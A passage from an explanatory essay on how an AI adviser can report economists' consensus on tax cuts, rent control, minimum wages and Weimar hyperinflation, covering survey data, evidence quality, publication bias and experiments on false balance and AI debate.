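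An adviser that quotes a tally should say whether it is weighted, because secondary sources often don't. PolicyEd's *What do economists think of rent control?* reports that in 2012, 1 percent of respondents agreed with a statement in favour of rent control. One of the 41 panelists would have been about 2 percent, so the figure must be weighted.

Weighting answers by confidence gives more weight to self-assured panelists as well as to expert ones, so it is not necessarily an improvement. Gordon and Dahl found that panelists were about 0.7 points more confident on statements in their own field. But panelists with a doctorate from Chicago were 1.5 points more confident than those with one from Berkeley, other things equal, and those who had worked in Washington were half a point more confident than those who had not.

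A single word in a statement can also change the result. In a 2017 Clark Center poll on tax cuts, Richard Thaler wrote that he would have fully agreed with one statement if it had said "nearly always" instead of "invariably". Two other panelists misread the second statement in that poll and had meant to disagree strongly. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, statements since September 2022 have used only two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, and a "measurable" one has a clear direction even if experts might dispute whether it is substantial. So a panelist who disagrees that a policy does substantial harm may still think it does some harm.

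### Do economists split into camps?

Gordon and Dahl tested whether economists divide into a left-wing and a right-wing school, in which case a tally of their answers would mostly reflect how many of each were on the panel. They used 41 panelists' answers to 80 statements from 2011 and 2012. Only 6 percent of the answers contradicted the majority view, and on 32 statements nobody contradicted it.

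This definition of consensus is generous, because it doesn't count uncertainty as dissent. Gordon and Dahl counted the answers on whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1 percent in 2012 as consensus, though 41 percent were uncertain and 54 percent disagreed. When they counted every answer except the most common one as dissent, the share rose to 30 percent.

They then searched statistically for clusters of like-minded panelists and found only three or four individuals with unusual views. For statements about fairness or market failure, the researchers also marked which answer a believer in free markets would give. If the panel had been split into two camps, some panelists would have consistently chosen that answer and others would have avoided it, but the actual spread was no wider than chance would produce. Panelists who shared a university or a graduate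 school were no more likely to agree, while those who had worked in Washington for the same party were slightly more likely to, though that result was of borderline significance.

The amount of research made far more difference. Where there was a large literature, answers were 25 percentage points less likely to be "uncertain" and 8 points less likely to contradict the majority than where there was none. Gordon and Dahl concluded that economists' prior beliefs matter mainly when evidence is scarce. But their study covered a small elite and relied on their own judgment of which literatures were large and which answers were market-friendly.

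A blog reply, *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, cites a survey in which economics professors who voted Democratic often gave quite different answers from those who voted Republican. The survey asked whether government should intervene more, and the answers depend on values as well as forecasts, so its finding and Gordon and Dahl's may both be right. Gürdal and Torul also cite later research on the panel that identifies ideology as one source of disagreement. Gordon and Dahl's result is good evidence that economists don't divide into two solid blocs, but it is not good evidence that politics has no influence on their answers.

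For a wider sample, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, surveyed members of the American Economic Association (AEA), repeating many statements from surveys in 1990, 2000 and 2011. The published version appeared in 2024. About 1,400 economists in the United States could agree, agree with a proviso or disagree with 46 statements. One of the measures of consensus was relative entropy,

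ε = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

where the p's are the shares giving each answer. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide equally, and the survey treated 0.80 or less as a sign of consensus. "Strong" consensus also required at least 67 percent on one side and a pattern of answers unlikely to arise by chance.

Fifteen statements reached strong consensus and only one showed no consensus. Of the 37 statements that also appeared in 2011, the share with strong consensus rose from 13.5 to 29.7 percent. Some of this agreement is weaker than it appears, because "agree with a proviso" counts as agreement. For example, 69 percent agreed outright that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare, and another 25 percent agreed with a proviso.

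### What makes evidence good

In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to a policy by chance. In 2008, for example, Oregon held a lottery for places in its public health insurance programme. Winners and losers differed only by luck, so researchers could attribute later differences between the two groups to the insurance, within a known margin of error. But no government will randomise its national tax rate, and experiments can rarely be used to test the claims in folk economic narratives.

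In a natural experiment, a law or an accident does the sorting. In 1994 San Francisco's voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980 and left newer ones alone. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian, in a study published in 2019, compared buildings from either side of that line. The basic calculation in such studies is

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

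and it is only as good as the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. A simple correlation lacks even this. If tax revenue rises after a tax cut, it might have risen faster without one.

Economists use models to derive consequences from assumptions. This can show what would have to be true for a claim to hold, but someone still has to measure whether those conditions exist. Motives require a different method. Historians infer them from letters, accounts and timing, as with Ford's pay rise. These records can make one explanation more likely than another but seldom rule out the rest.

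Panels that write medical guidelines use a scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low in quality. In the standard version, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, indirectness (the studies covered different people or a different treatment) or signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. They then decide separately whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation. Because that decision also depends on costs and on what patients value, good evidence can lead to a weak recommendation.

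An adviser shouldn't copy GRADE's starting grades. They would rate nearly all evidence in economics "low", including the San Francisco study, and they can't be used for claims about motive. GRADE's reasons for lowering a grade apply better to economics. One of them, indirectness, is especially common there, because a study of a small rise in the minimum wage is only indirect evidence about a large one.

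Under its 2010 guidance, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, by judgment rather than by formula. A reader who disputes the confidence can see which rating to question. An adviser could do the same for a component claim in one sentence, for instance "Most economists expect this, but nobody has tested it directly."

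The number of published studies is a poor guide to the strength of evidence. *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (2017), by John Ioannidis, T. D. Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos, examined about 64,000 estimates from more than 6,700 studies on 159 topics. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. The paper found that median power was 18 percent or less, and that in half of the topics nearly 90 percent of the results came from studies with too little power.

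Low power also exaggerates the effects that studies find. At 18 percent power, the true effect is about 1.04 times the study's standard error, the typical size of its random error. A statistically significant estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so it must be nearly 1.9 times the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, they publish these overestimates disproportionately. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos compared published results with an average of the adequately powered ones and concluded that nearly 80 percent of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two and in a third of cases by a factor of four or more. Their benchmark also comes from published research, so it may be too high. An adviser that has found a single striking study should expect the true effect to be smaller than the study reports.

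### Tax cuts pay for themselves

People who tell this story usually merge the claim that lower tax rates make the economy grow with the claim that this growth brings in enough tax to replace the revenue lost to the cut. In the Clark Center's 2012 poll, 14 of 40 panelists agreed that a cut in federal income tax rates would raise output within five years, 14 were uncertain and three disagreed. None agreed that the cut would raise total tax revenue, while 28 disagreed and three were uncertain.

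Panellists who had advised presidents of both parties were sceptical of the claim. Edward Lazear, who chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, saw little if any evidence that tax rates were above the level that maximises revenue. Goolsbee, who held the same post under Barack Obama, compared the claim to denying the moon landing.

A simple model shows how much people would have to respond. Suppose everyone pays the same rate t, and e is the percentage by which taxable income rises when the share of income that people keep, 1 − t, rises by 1 percent. Revenue then peaks at

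t* = 1 / (1 + e)

Emmanuel Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz reviewed the research in 2012 and put the best estimates of e, the elasticity of taxable income, between 0.12 and 0.40, which places the revenue-maximizing tax rate between 71 and 89 percent. A cut from 37 percent, the current top federal rate, would pay for itself only if e exceeded 1.7. The revenue-maximizing rate is lower for a tax that applies only to high incomes, but on these estimates still well above 37 percent. The same model implies that a small cut from 70 percent, the top rate when Reagan took office, might have cost very little. The adviser should agree with a user who says that tax cuts can sometimes pay for themselves.

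The Mercatus Center's *In Actual Dollars, Tax Cuts Boost Revenue Time After Time* dissents using a different method, arguing that revenue has always been higher five years after a cut in rates. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the panel's question, which was whether revenue would be higher than it would have been without the cut. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and the population by 1 percent, revenue in dollars grows by about 22 percent in five years even if nobody is better off. The piece also cites Reagan's 1986 reform, which ended many deductions and raised taxes on companies while lowering rates.

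Other advocates make more careful claims. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Exciting New Research on the Laffer Curve* quotes a modelling study in which raising the top rate by two points, to 39 percent, increases total taxes by only about 0.2 percent. This is an argument that higher rates would raise little revenue, but it still implies that lower rates would lose some. A blogger at Econlib (2012) agreed with the panel about income tax but thought one could make a case for the corporate tax. The large corporate tax cut of 2017 later tested this. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cut raised investment, but that the extra growth recovered only about 2 percentage points of a direct cost equal to 41 percent of corporate tax revenue.

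The dispute over the revenue claim comes mainly from a weak method, while the facts about growth are uncertain. People also disagree about values, since someone who wants a smaller government may favour a tax cut because it loses revenue.

### Rent control makes housing affordable

The word "affordable" complicates this story, because a controlled rent helps the person who already has the flat. Aaron Edlin voted "uncertain" in the New York poll, but commented that sitting tenants would find their homes more affordable and that people looking for a home would probably find fewer. Eric Maskin, also "uncertain", made much the same distinction. Christopher Udry agreed with the statement and added that the freeze should work in the short run. These panelists expected almost the same effects as the majority.

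The San Francisco study supports both parts of Edlin's comment. Tenants in the newly controlled buildings were 10 to 20 percent more likely to stay at their address. But landlords converted and redeveloped buildings, and the supply of rental housing in the affected buildings fell by 15 percent. Diamond, McQuade and Qian estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5 percent. The American Enterprise Institute (2026) cites the 15 percent figure in a fact sheet against rent control. An adviser that repeats the figure should make clear that it refers to the affected buildings, not the whole city.

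This is also only indirect evidence about a freeze in New York, where the stabilised apartments already have regulated rents. Of the 41 panelists, 33 agreed that the freeze would substantially deter private investment. Michael Greenstone disagreed because he thought the stabilised apartments formed a largely separate market, and Judith Chevalier was uncertain for a similar reason. More panelists, 39, agreed that looser building regulations would boost investment.

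Campaigners for rent control don't necessarily dispute its effect on supply. The Climate and Community Institute (2026) argues that national rent control would bring immediate relief and limit gentrification while slower measures add to the supply of housing. Its disagreement with the panel is partly factual, since new building might not replace the homes landlords withdraw. The rest is a value judgement about how to weigh the interests of a tenant who would otherwise have to move this year against those of someone who will be looking for a flat in ten years.

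### Minimum wages destroy jobs

The panel's answers on this story vary with the proposed minimum wage and the wording of the statement. In the 2013 poll on a $9 minimum, 34 percent expected noticeable harm and 32 percent disagreed. In 2015, according to the Cato Institute, only 26 percent expected a $15 minimum to reduce the employment of low-wage workers significantly. The 2021 statement was that a $15 minimum would lower employment "in many states", without specifying by how much. The Cato Institute reports that 50 percent agreed, 16 percent disagreed and 34 percent were uncertain. Partisans on either side can therefore cite a result that supports them. Daron Acemoglu's comment in the Clark Center's 2015 poll may explain some of the variation. He thought that low minimum wages have no significant effect on employment but that the effect probably grows as the minimum rises.

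Economists as a whole have become more doubtful that minimum wages cause job losses. In the AEA surveys, the share who agreed outright that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell from 63 percent in 1990 to 46 percent in 2000, 40 percent in 2011 and 30 percent in the latest survey. The latest answers split almost equally between agreement, agreement with a proviso and disagreement. Publication bias may have helped to sustain the earlier consensus. Doucouliagos and Stanley examined 64 American studies in 2009 and found that the estimated job losses largely disappeared after they corrected for a preference for publishing results that showed statistically significant job losses.

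The newest evidence comes from California, which raised the minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour in 2024. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Michael Reich of Berkeley, who found that average weekly pay rose by 11 percent and prices by about 1.5 percent, while employment did not fall. In contrast, Fox Business' *Study shows that California's $20 minimum wage hike cost state 18,000 jobs* reports that a team led by Jeffrey Clemens of the University of California, San Diego, estimated that fast-food employment fell by 2.3 to 3.9 percent in California while growing slightly in the rest of the country. The Sling has published a critique of the team's work.

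These results are closer together than the headlines suggest. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, analysed two official sets of employment data in 32 different ways. The estimated own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in pay, ranged from −0.29 to +0.26. With an 11 percent rise in pay, this would mean anything from a 3.2 percent fall in employment to a 2.9 percent rise. Much of the Clemens team's range lies within this one. The researchers therefore disagree mainly about method, especially which data to use and which workers elsewhere make a fair comparison. Dube also found that workers left their jobs much less often after the raise, as one would expect if employers had monopsony power. In that case, a higher minimum wage need not reduce employment.

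Even a definite answer would not settle the policy question. If pay rose by 11 percent and employment fell by 2.7 percent (about one job in 37), fast-food workers as a group would earn about 8 percent more. In the 2013 poll, Robert Hall and Thaler disagreed largely about values. Hall objected that the gains go to somewhat more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled, and Thaler replied in effect that every way of helping the poor has costs and that this one was "not bad".

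### Hyperinflation brought Hitler to power

The events in this story happened, but nearly a decade apart. German prices exploded in 1923, and the government ended the hyperinflation that November with a new currency. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

| National election | Nazi share of the vote | Average number of unemployed that year |
|---|---|---|
| May 1924 | 6.5% (in an alliance) | 0.9 million |
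| December 1924 | 3.0% | 0.9 million |
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 1.4 million |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 3.1 million |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 5.6 million |

The Nazi Party's support collapsed after the hyperinflation and soared during the Depression, as German consumer prices fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 1932. This timing makes it hard to argue that hyperinflation directly caused the Nazi vote.

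A more careful version of the story survives this objection. The inflation wiped out middle-class savings, many of the savers deserted the moderate parties during the 1920s, and some of them may later have turned to the Nazis. The timing allows for this, so testing it requires comparing places. *Spoils of War* (Gregori Galofré-Vilà, 2023) compared German cities with different rates of inflation and found no higher Nazi vote where inflation had been worse, though a small party for people who had lost their savings did better there. By contrast, Galofré-Vilà and three colleagues found in 2021 that the Nazis gained more votes in districts hit harder by the spending cuts and tax rises of the early 1930s. These are correlations across places, and they can't detect an effect that spread evenly over the whole country, such as a general loss of trust in the republic.

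Votes also explain only part of how Hitler came to power. The Nazi share of the vote had fallen to 33 percent in November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler after conservative politicians argued for it. Historians assess those decisions by drawing inferences from archives, and economists have no special authority on them.

The dates largely settle the factual dispute about the direct link, but the dispute about the indirect link is over method. The usual policy lesson is that governments must fear inflation above all else. *Misremembering Weimar* (Lukas Haffert, Nils Redeker and Tobias Rommel, 2021) found that many Germans remember the hyperinflation and the Depression as a single crisis. For someone who separates the two, the history is at least as much a warning about mass unemployment. How much unemployment to risk to keep prices stable remains a value judgment.

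### The argument for deferring to economists

Few users can check a natural experiment for themselves, and the case for relying on economists instead has four premises:

1. On a precisely stated economic question, economists are more likely to be right than other people.
2. Evidence produces their agreement, and shared politics or imitation does not.
3. The poll records the views of people who are qualified to answer the question.
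4. The user's claim is the one that the economists answered.

If all four hold, the adviser should treat expert agreement as strong evidence for the claim, even when it cannot assess the studies.

Past errors count against the first premise. In 2000, 72 percent of the economists in the AEA survey agreed, with or without a proviso, that governments should leave the business cycle to the Federal Reserve and avoid activist fiscal policy. Only 33 percent agreed in the latest survey. Unless the economy changed a great deal between the two surveys, one of these majorities was wrong. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suggest that new research explains the largest shifts, but they did not test this.

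Defenders of the premise can reply that it only compares economists' views with popular stories. Economists' mistakes do not make a story about a restaurant napkin any more reliable, and experts should change their minds when new evidence arrives. Economists' record also differs by subject. Between 94 and 95 percent of economists have agreed about tariffs in every survey since 1990. An adviser can reasonably put more trust in a consensus that has lasted thirty years than in a recent one about managing recessions.

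The second premise faces the objection from ideology. In the AEA survey, 47 percent of respondents called themselves liberal or very liberal and 11 percent conservative or very conservative. Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang showed 2,425 economists statements with randomly varied attributions, and found that agreement dropped when the same statement appeared under the name of a less mainstream author. Shared leanings of this kind make a majority less informative. If n experts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

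n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 41 panelists and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five.

A consensus is stronger evidence when the experts' politics don't easily explain it. Economists lean left and have no obvious political motive to reject rent control, so their agreement there is more convincing than their agreement that income should be more equal. But their agreement may also come from shared textbooks. In the Clark Center's 2012 poll on rent control, Richard Schmalensee commented that the claim that rent control had helped was wrong unless all the textbooks were. The San Francisco study, published seven years later, could have contradicted the panel but largely supported it. That is a better reason to trust economists on this subject than the size of the 2012 majority.

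Critics of the third premise point out that the panel is narrow. Ten institutions employ about half of the 179 economists in Gürdal and Torul's data. Wider surveys offer some reassurance. About 93 percent of the AEA members who took part in 1990 agreed, with or without a proviso, that rent ceilings reduce the quantity and quality of housing. Many panelists also vote on subjects outside their own field. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists were about 3 percentage points less likely to be uncertain but no more likely to contradict the majority, so including non-specialists seems to add uncertainty to the result without reversing it. This finding doesn't help with the Hitler story, because the people qualified to judge it are mostly historians.

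The fourth premise fails most often in conversation. Panelists judged the effect of one freeze on the availability of housing in one city, but a user who mentions rent control may be worried about an elderly neighbour's lease. Economic expertise alone also can't settle some of the survey statements. In the AEA survey, 86 percent agreed that the distribution of income in the United States should be more equal. Economists can estimate what a more equal distribution would cost and who would pay for it, but a user has no particular reason to defer to them on whether it would be worth the cost.

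## False balance and false certainty

An adviser that knows how far economists agree on a question can still mislead the user about it. In 2012, no member of the Clark Center panel agreed that a cut in income tax rates would raise total revenue. If the adviser writes one paragraph for that claim and a matching one against it, the user may well conclude that economists are divided, even if every sentence is accurate.

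False balance and false certainty are both errors in the weight an answer gives each position, meaning how likely it makes that position look. The warranted weight is how likely the position would look to an impartial reader who knew the evidence and what experts think of it. An answer shows false balance when it weights the positions too equally, and false certainty when it gives one position all the weight although others deserve some.

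An adviser can give two positions similar weight without creating false balance. The panel was almost evenly split on the $9 minimum wage, so an adviser that does this for that question is accurately reporting a real dispute.

Neutrality on values is a separate matter, because evidence can't determine how much weight a value deserves. No study could show, for example, that the case for a small state over a large one deserves a weight of 80 percent. An adviser may decline to take sides on such a question, and some AI developers have written rules about when it should. But that is no reason to treat the revenue claim as an open question when it comes up in the same conversation.

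Vagueness is a separate problem. "Economists have debated this for years" is true of the minimum wage, but also of tariffs, on which economists largely agree. The sentence leaves readers to guess how much support each side has, and they may well guess that it is equal.

### Measuring the error

A simple measure of both errors is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights given and the weights warranted:

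D = ½ (|a₁ − w₁| + |a₂ − w₂| + … + |aₙ − wₙ|)

where a is the weight that the answer gives each position and w the weight that the position warrants. Each set of weights adds up to 1. An adviser has to estimate w from expert agreement and evidence quality, so D is only as good as that estimate.

Suppose the view that a tax cut will lose revenue warrants a weight of 0.95 and the view that it will raise revenue warrants 0.05, but the answer gives each 0.5. Each weight is off by 0.45, so D, which is half the sum of the differences, is also 0.45. Halving the sum avoids counting the same error twice, since any extra weight on one position must come from another. D is therefore the share of the total weight that is misplaced.

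| Weights given | Weights warranted | D | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 95/5 | 0.45 | Serious false balance |
| 100/0 | 95/5 | 0.05 | Slight false certainty |
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 0.10 | Slight false balance |
| 100/0 | 60/40 | 0.40 | Serious false certainty |
| 40/60 | 60/40 | 0.20 | Leans the wrong way |

D measures the size of an error but not its kind, so anyone who uses it also has to check whether the answer was too even, too one-sided or tilted towards the weaker position.

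The measure also shows roughly when each error is worse. If the stronger of two positions warrants a weight of w, an even split scores w − 0.5 and a flat statement that the stronger position is right scores 1 − w. These are equal when w is 0.75. So stating a claim flatly is a smaller error than calling it an open question if the claim is 90 percent likely to be right, but a larger one if it is 60 percent likely. An adviser can usually avoid the choice by telling the user roughly how likely the claim is. D counts a given amount of misplaced weight as equally bad in every case, although a user who is about to act on a claim may lose more from false certainty than from too much doubt.

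It is hard to measure how much weight an answer gives each position, and word counts can mislead. An adviser might spend 200 words on the story of Laffer's napkin and then add, "Almost no economist thinks income tax cuts pay for themselves today." The reader would know which position is weaker, even though nearly all the words were about it. Unfamiliar views also take more words to explain than familiar ones.

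Counting experts is also an imperfect way to estimate how much weight a claim deserves. If every member of a panel thinks a claim is 70 percent likely to be true and therefore votes "agree", the count shows 100 percent agreement, even though the panel's own judgment warrants only 70 percent confidence.

### Do people misread an even split?

Media critics developed the charge of false balance in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly over news reports that quoted deniers of human-caused climate change alongside climate scientists. Their argument applies to economics too. Most people can't check the evidence themselves, so they go by what experts seem to think, which they learn from whoever presents the disagreement. If the presenter treats two positions alike, people infer that the positions have similar support, and they don't fully correct this even when they know how many experts hold each one. When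 one position has far more support, they form a false belief about expert opinion, which may distort their own opinion or which policies they support.

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) used the Clark Center panel's votes to test this argument's central inference. About 400 Americans each saw one of four statements and the percentage of economists who gave each answer to it.

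| Statement, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

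A control group saw only these figures. The other participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the carbon tax, one economist called the statement "as clear as economics gets", and the other objected that a sufficient carbon tax was not feasible worldwide. Everyone then rated how much the experts agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen experts would share an opinion, and predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement.

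The comments made the economists seem less united on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but hardly changed the ratings for the other two statements. People who had read the comments were also less willing to say that economists agreed enough on the carbon tax and taxi fares to guide government policy. The effects were small. Setting aside the experiment's other factors, the difference in the comments' effect between the two kinds of statement accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in perceived agreement and about 2 percent for the policy question. This difference was not statistically significant for the prediction about 20 further economists taken alone.

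Koehler had found the same pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated each film's overall score. Adding excerpts from the best and the worst review made them distinguish less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two of the experiments and 0.59 in the third, where participants rated each excerpt before estimating the score. The effect may therefore grow as people pay more attention to the excerpts.

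All of these participants could see the exact tally. A user who reads two opposing arguments without a tally has less information to correct the impression, and might be misled further. But the participants earned 25 cents each for a few minutes' work, and probably few of them felt strongly about taxi fares, so someone who has believed the story about Reagan's tax cuts for thirty years may react differently.

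It is still unclear why the comments had this effect. Participants may not have taken into account that a dissenting comment appeared only because somebody had picked a dissenter. Two opposing comments may also have made them imagine two camps and move towards the midpoint, or simply made them feel unsure. Koehler had told them how the comments were chosen, so an adviser probably can't fix the problem just by mentioning that it has quoted one economist from each side. The order of the comments also had a small effect. When participants read the same comments with the one in favour first, they were more inclined to think that there was enough agreement to guide policy (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale).

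A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie. Imundo and Rapp (2021) examined in three experiments on climate change whether such a statement could repair the harm done by false balance. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that participants gave the contrarians less weight after reading a statement that emphasised the consensus.

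This seems to conflict with Koehler's result, since those participants also knew where most experts stood and the comments still affected them. Most likely, knowing the balance of opinion helps but doesn't undo all of the damage. The form may matter too, because readers of a table have to work out what 93 percent implies, while a sentence such as "Nearly all the economists on the panel agree" tells them. Koehler also cites an experiment on vaccines and autism in which the figures did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of scientists. An adviser that quotes a dissenter should therefore state the balance of opinion in words, close to the quotation, and not rely on a percentage elsewhere in the answer.

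There is weaker evidence for the last step of the critics' argument, that a false belief about what experts think leads to a false belief about the issue. Rode and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier experiments and found good evidence that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change raises their estimate of how many scientists agree, but mixed evidence that it changes their other attitudes to climate change. Similarly, in Sapienza and Zingales's telephone survey, telling people that experts agreed barely raised support for a carbon tax. Misinforming a user about what economists think is still an error, even if it doesn't change the user's own opinion.

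### When hearing both sides helps

Equal time can also help people find the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources and taking questions. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

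| What the judges heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between two advisers | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 448 | 61% | 60% |
| One adviser, arguing for the correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

In the debates, false claims got as much time as true ones, and the judges still moved towards the truth. Their confidence was also better calibrated than after sessions with one adviser. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after single-adviser sessions. Lower is better, but answering "50 percent" every time would score 0.25, so even after debates people did only slightly better than that. The conference version by Rahman and colleagues adds climate claims and reports an overall advantage of 4 to 10 percent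 for debate.

Much of that advantage comes from the comparison with an adviser that was wrong half the time. If judges responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

where p is the share of claims on which the adviser argues for the correct answer. This reaches the debates' 70 percent when p is about 0.7. An adviser that is right more often than that would leave people better informed by arguing for its own view than by staging a debate. On the disputed parts of an economic story it may not be right that often, and the user usually can't tell when it is wrong.

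Koehler's result and this one are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Koehler asked what the experts thought, and participants already had the answer in the percentages, so two extra comments could only distort their view of it. The judges in the debates had to decide whether a claim was true, and had no tally of expert opinion. They also got far more than a sentence from each side. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and the judges could question the debaters and compare their sources.

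*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of AI judges on code and logic problems, found that criticism of an answer helped when it led the judge to check the answer, but not when the judge accepted it on the critic's authority. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. Human users may behave differently, but the finding suggests that an adviser can give one good objection to a story without staging a whole debate.

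A user who reads "Some economists say Ford's workers paid for their own raise by buying cars, and others disagree" learns only that economists disagree. If the adviser adds that each worker would have had to buy nearly five cars a year to cover the raise, the user can check the claim. Rahman and colleagues didn't compare debate with an adviser that sets out the arguments on both sides and then says which is stronger. That format is the most relevant alternative for an AI adviser, and it could plausibly do better than either format they tested.

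### Assumptions that both sides share

In November 2020 Laura Kuenssberg, then the BBC's political editor, described Britain's public finances as a credit card that was "absolutely maxed out". In a letter, IPPR's *Economists urge BBC to rethink 'inappropriate' reporting of UK economy*, a group of economists objected that this misrepresented the limits on government spending. Kuenssberg's comparison is a short version of a folk economic narrative in which the country has overspent like a careless household and must now cut back.

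That complaint eventually led to a review of the BBC's coverage of taxation, public spending, borrowing and debt, according to *hidden assumptions that frame our lives* (Malik, 2023). The journalist Michael Blastland and the economist Andrew Dilnot carried out the review for the BBC's board. Nieman Lab's *This report sees journalistic “bias” less as partisanship* (2023) reports that they drew on 11,000 pieces of output from October 2021 to March 2022, looked closely at about 1,000 of them and interviewed more than 100 people.

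Blastland and Dilnot found no consistent lean to either party in the coverage. They were more concerned about assumptions journalists made without noticing. Some journalists seemed to feel that government debt was simply bad, without realising that anyone could dispute this. Other people told the reviewers that the coverage took for granted that more public spending is good and that tax cuts are good. Those two assumptions appeal to different parties, and both hide the fact that money used for one purpose is not available for another.

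The usual measure of balance misses this fault. A report can be perfectly balanced between two parties and still contain serious false certainty about a claim they share. Suppose the parties agree that the economy will suffer unless debt falls soon, but disagree about whether spending cuts or tax rises would do less damage. A reporter gives each party's view half the weight, as the evidence warrants, so D for that question is 0. But by not questioning the shared claim about debt, the reporter has given it a weight of 1. If the evidence warrants only 0.6, D for that claim is 0.4, and nobody has calculated it because nobody listed the claim as a position.

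Politicians' choice of subject can have a similar effect. People in Wales pay 11 percent more in value-added tax, a tax on purchases, than in income tax. But the BBC gave income tax much more attention, partly because British governments don't usually mean value-added tax when they talk about tax cuts. A report can quote every party on income tax and still neglect people too poor to pay it.

An AI adviser faces the same problem when a user asks, "Should the government cut spending or raise taxes to get the debt under control?" The question assumes that the debt is out of control, and an even-handed comparison of the two options would leave that assumption unchallenged. Paired prompts, one from a supporter of cuts and one from a supporter of tax rises, wouldn't reveal the problem because both would contain the same assumption. The adviser has to look for claims that both sides accept and check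 whether economists dispute them.

The correction is often short. The BBC had reported that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, "needs to find" billions in savings to keep debt under control. Prospect quotes the reviewers' suggestion to write that Hunt *says* he needs to find them. Blastland and Dilnot also showed how to question the household comparison without dismissing it. Debt equal to 100 percent of a country's annual income may sound alarming, but many people can borrow 450 percent of theirs to buy a house. They added that there are plausible reasons why a lower figure might still be too much for a country, and that they weren't suggesting debt doesn't matter. An AI adviser that replaced "debt is bad" with "debt is harmless" would still be expressing false certainty.

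### Dissent

People can use warnings against false balance as an excuse to exclude minority views. An adviser that gives a minority view little weight may soon stop mentioning it, and then users have no chance to notice if it is right. Since 1990, economists have become much less likely to say outright that minimum wages reduce employment. An adviser that never mentioned the dissenters in 1990 would have omitted a view that many economists now hold.

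In Mainly Macro's *Fiscal reporting at the BBC* (2023), the economist Simon Wren-Lewis criticised the BBC for both false balance and false certainty. He argued that during the Brexit referendum it gave the two campaigns equal airtime on the economic consequences, although academic economists were close to unanimous. He also argued that in the years of austerity after 2009 it treated cutting the deficit as the most important goal of fiscal policy, although by his account most academic economists disagreed. Wren-Lewis thinks he may be the well-known academic mentioned in the review who felt that the BBC had largely ignored his views on debt in that period.

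He was a party to the austerity dispute, so his account of where economists stood isn't impartial. If it is roughly right, though, the BBC made the same mistake both times by weighting views according to their support among politicians instead of among people who had studied the question. Better weighting would have given the critics of austerity more airtime.

This answers part of the objection. An adviser can avoid false balance without leaving any view out, because false balance is about how much weight each view gets. Omitting a view that warrants a weight of 0.1 gives it a weight of zero, which is an error of 0.1. Imundo and Rapp recommend weight-of-evidence statements partly because these still allow "for fringe voices to be heard", though they add that this matters only if one considers it an important goal. Blastland and Dilnot wrote that almost nothing in their review was "about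 stopping people saying things".

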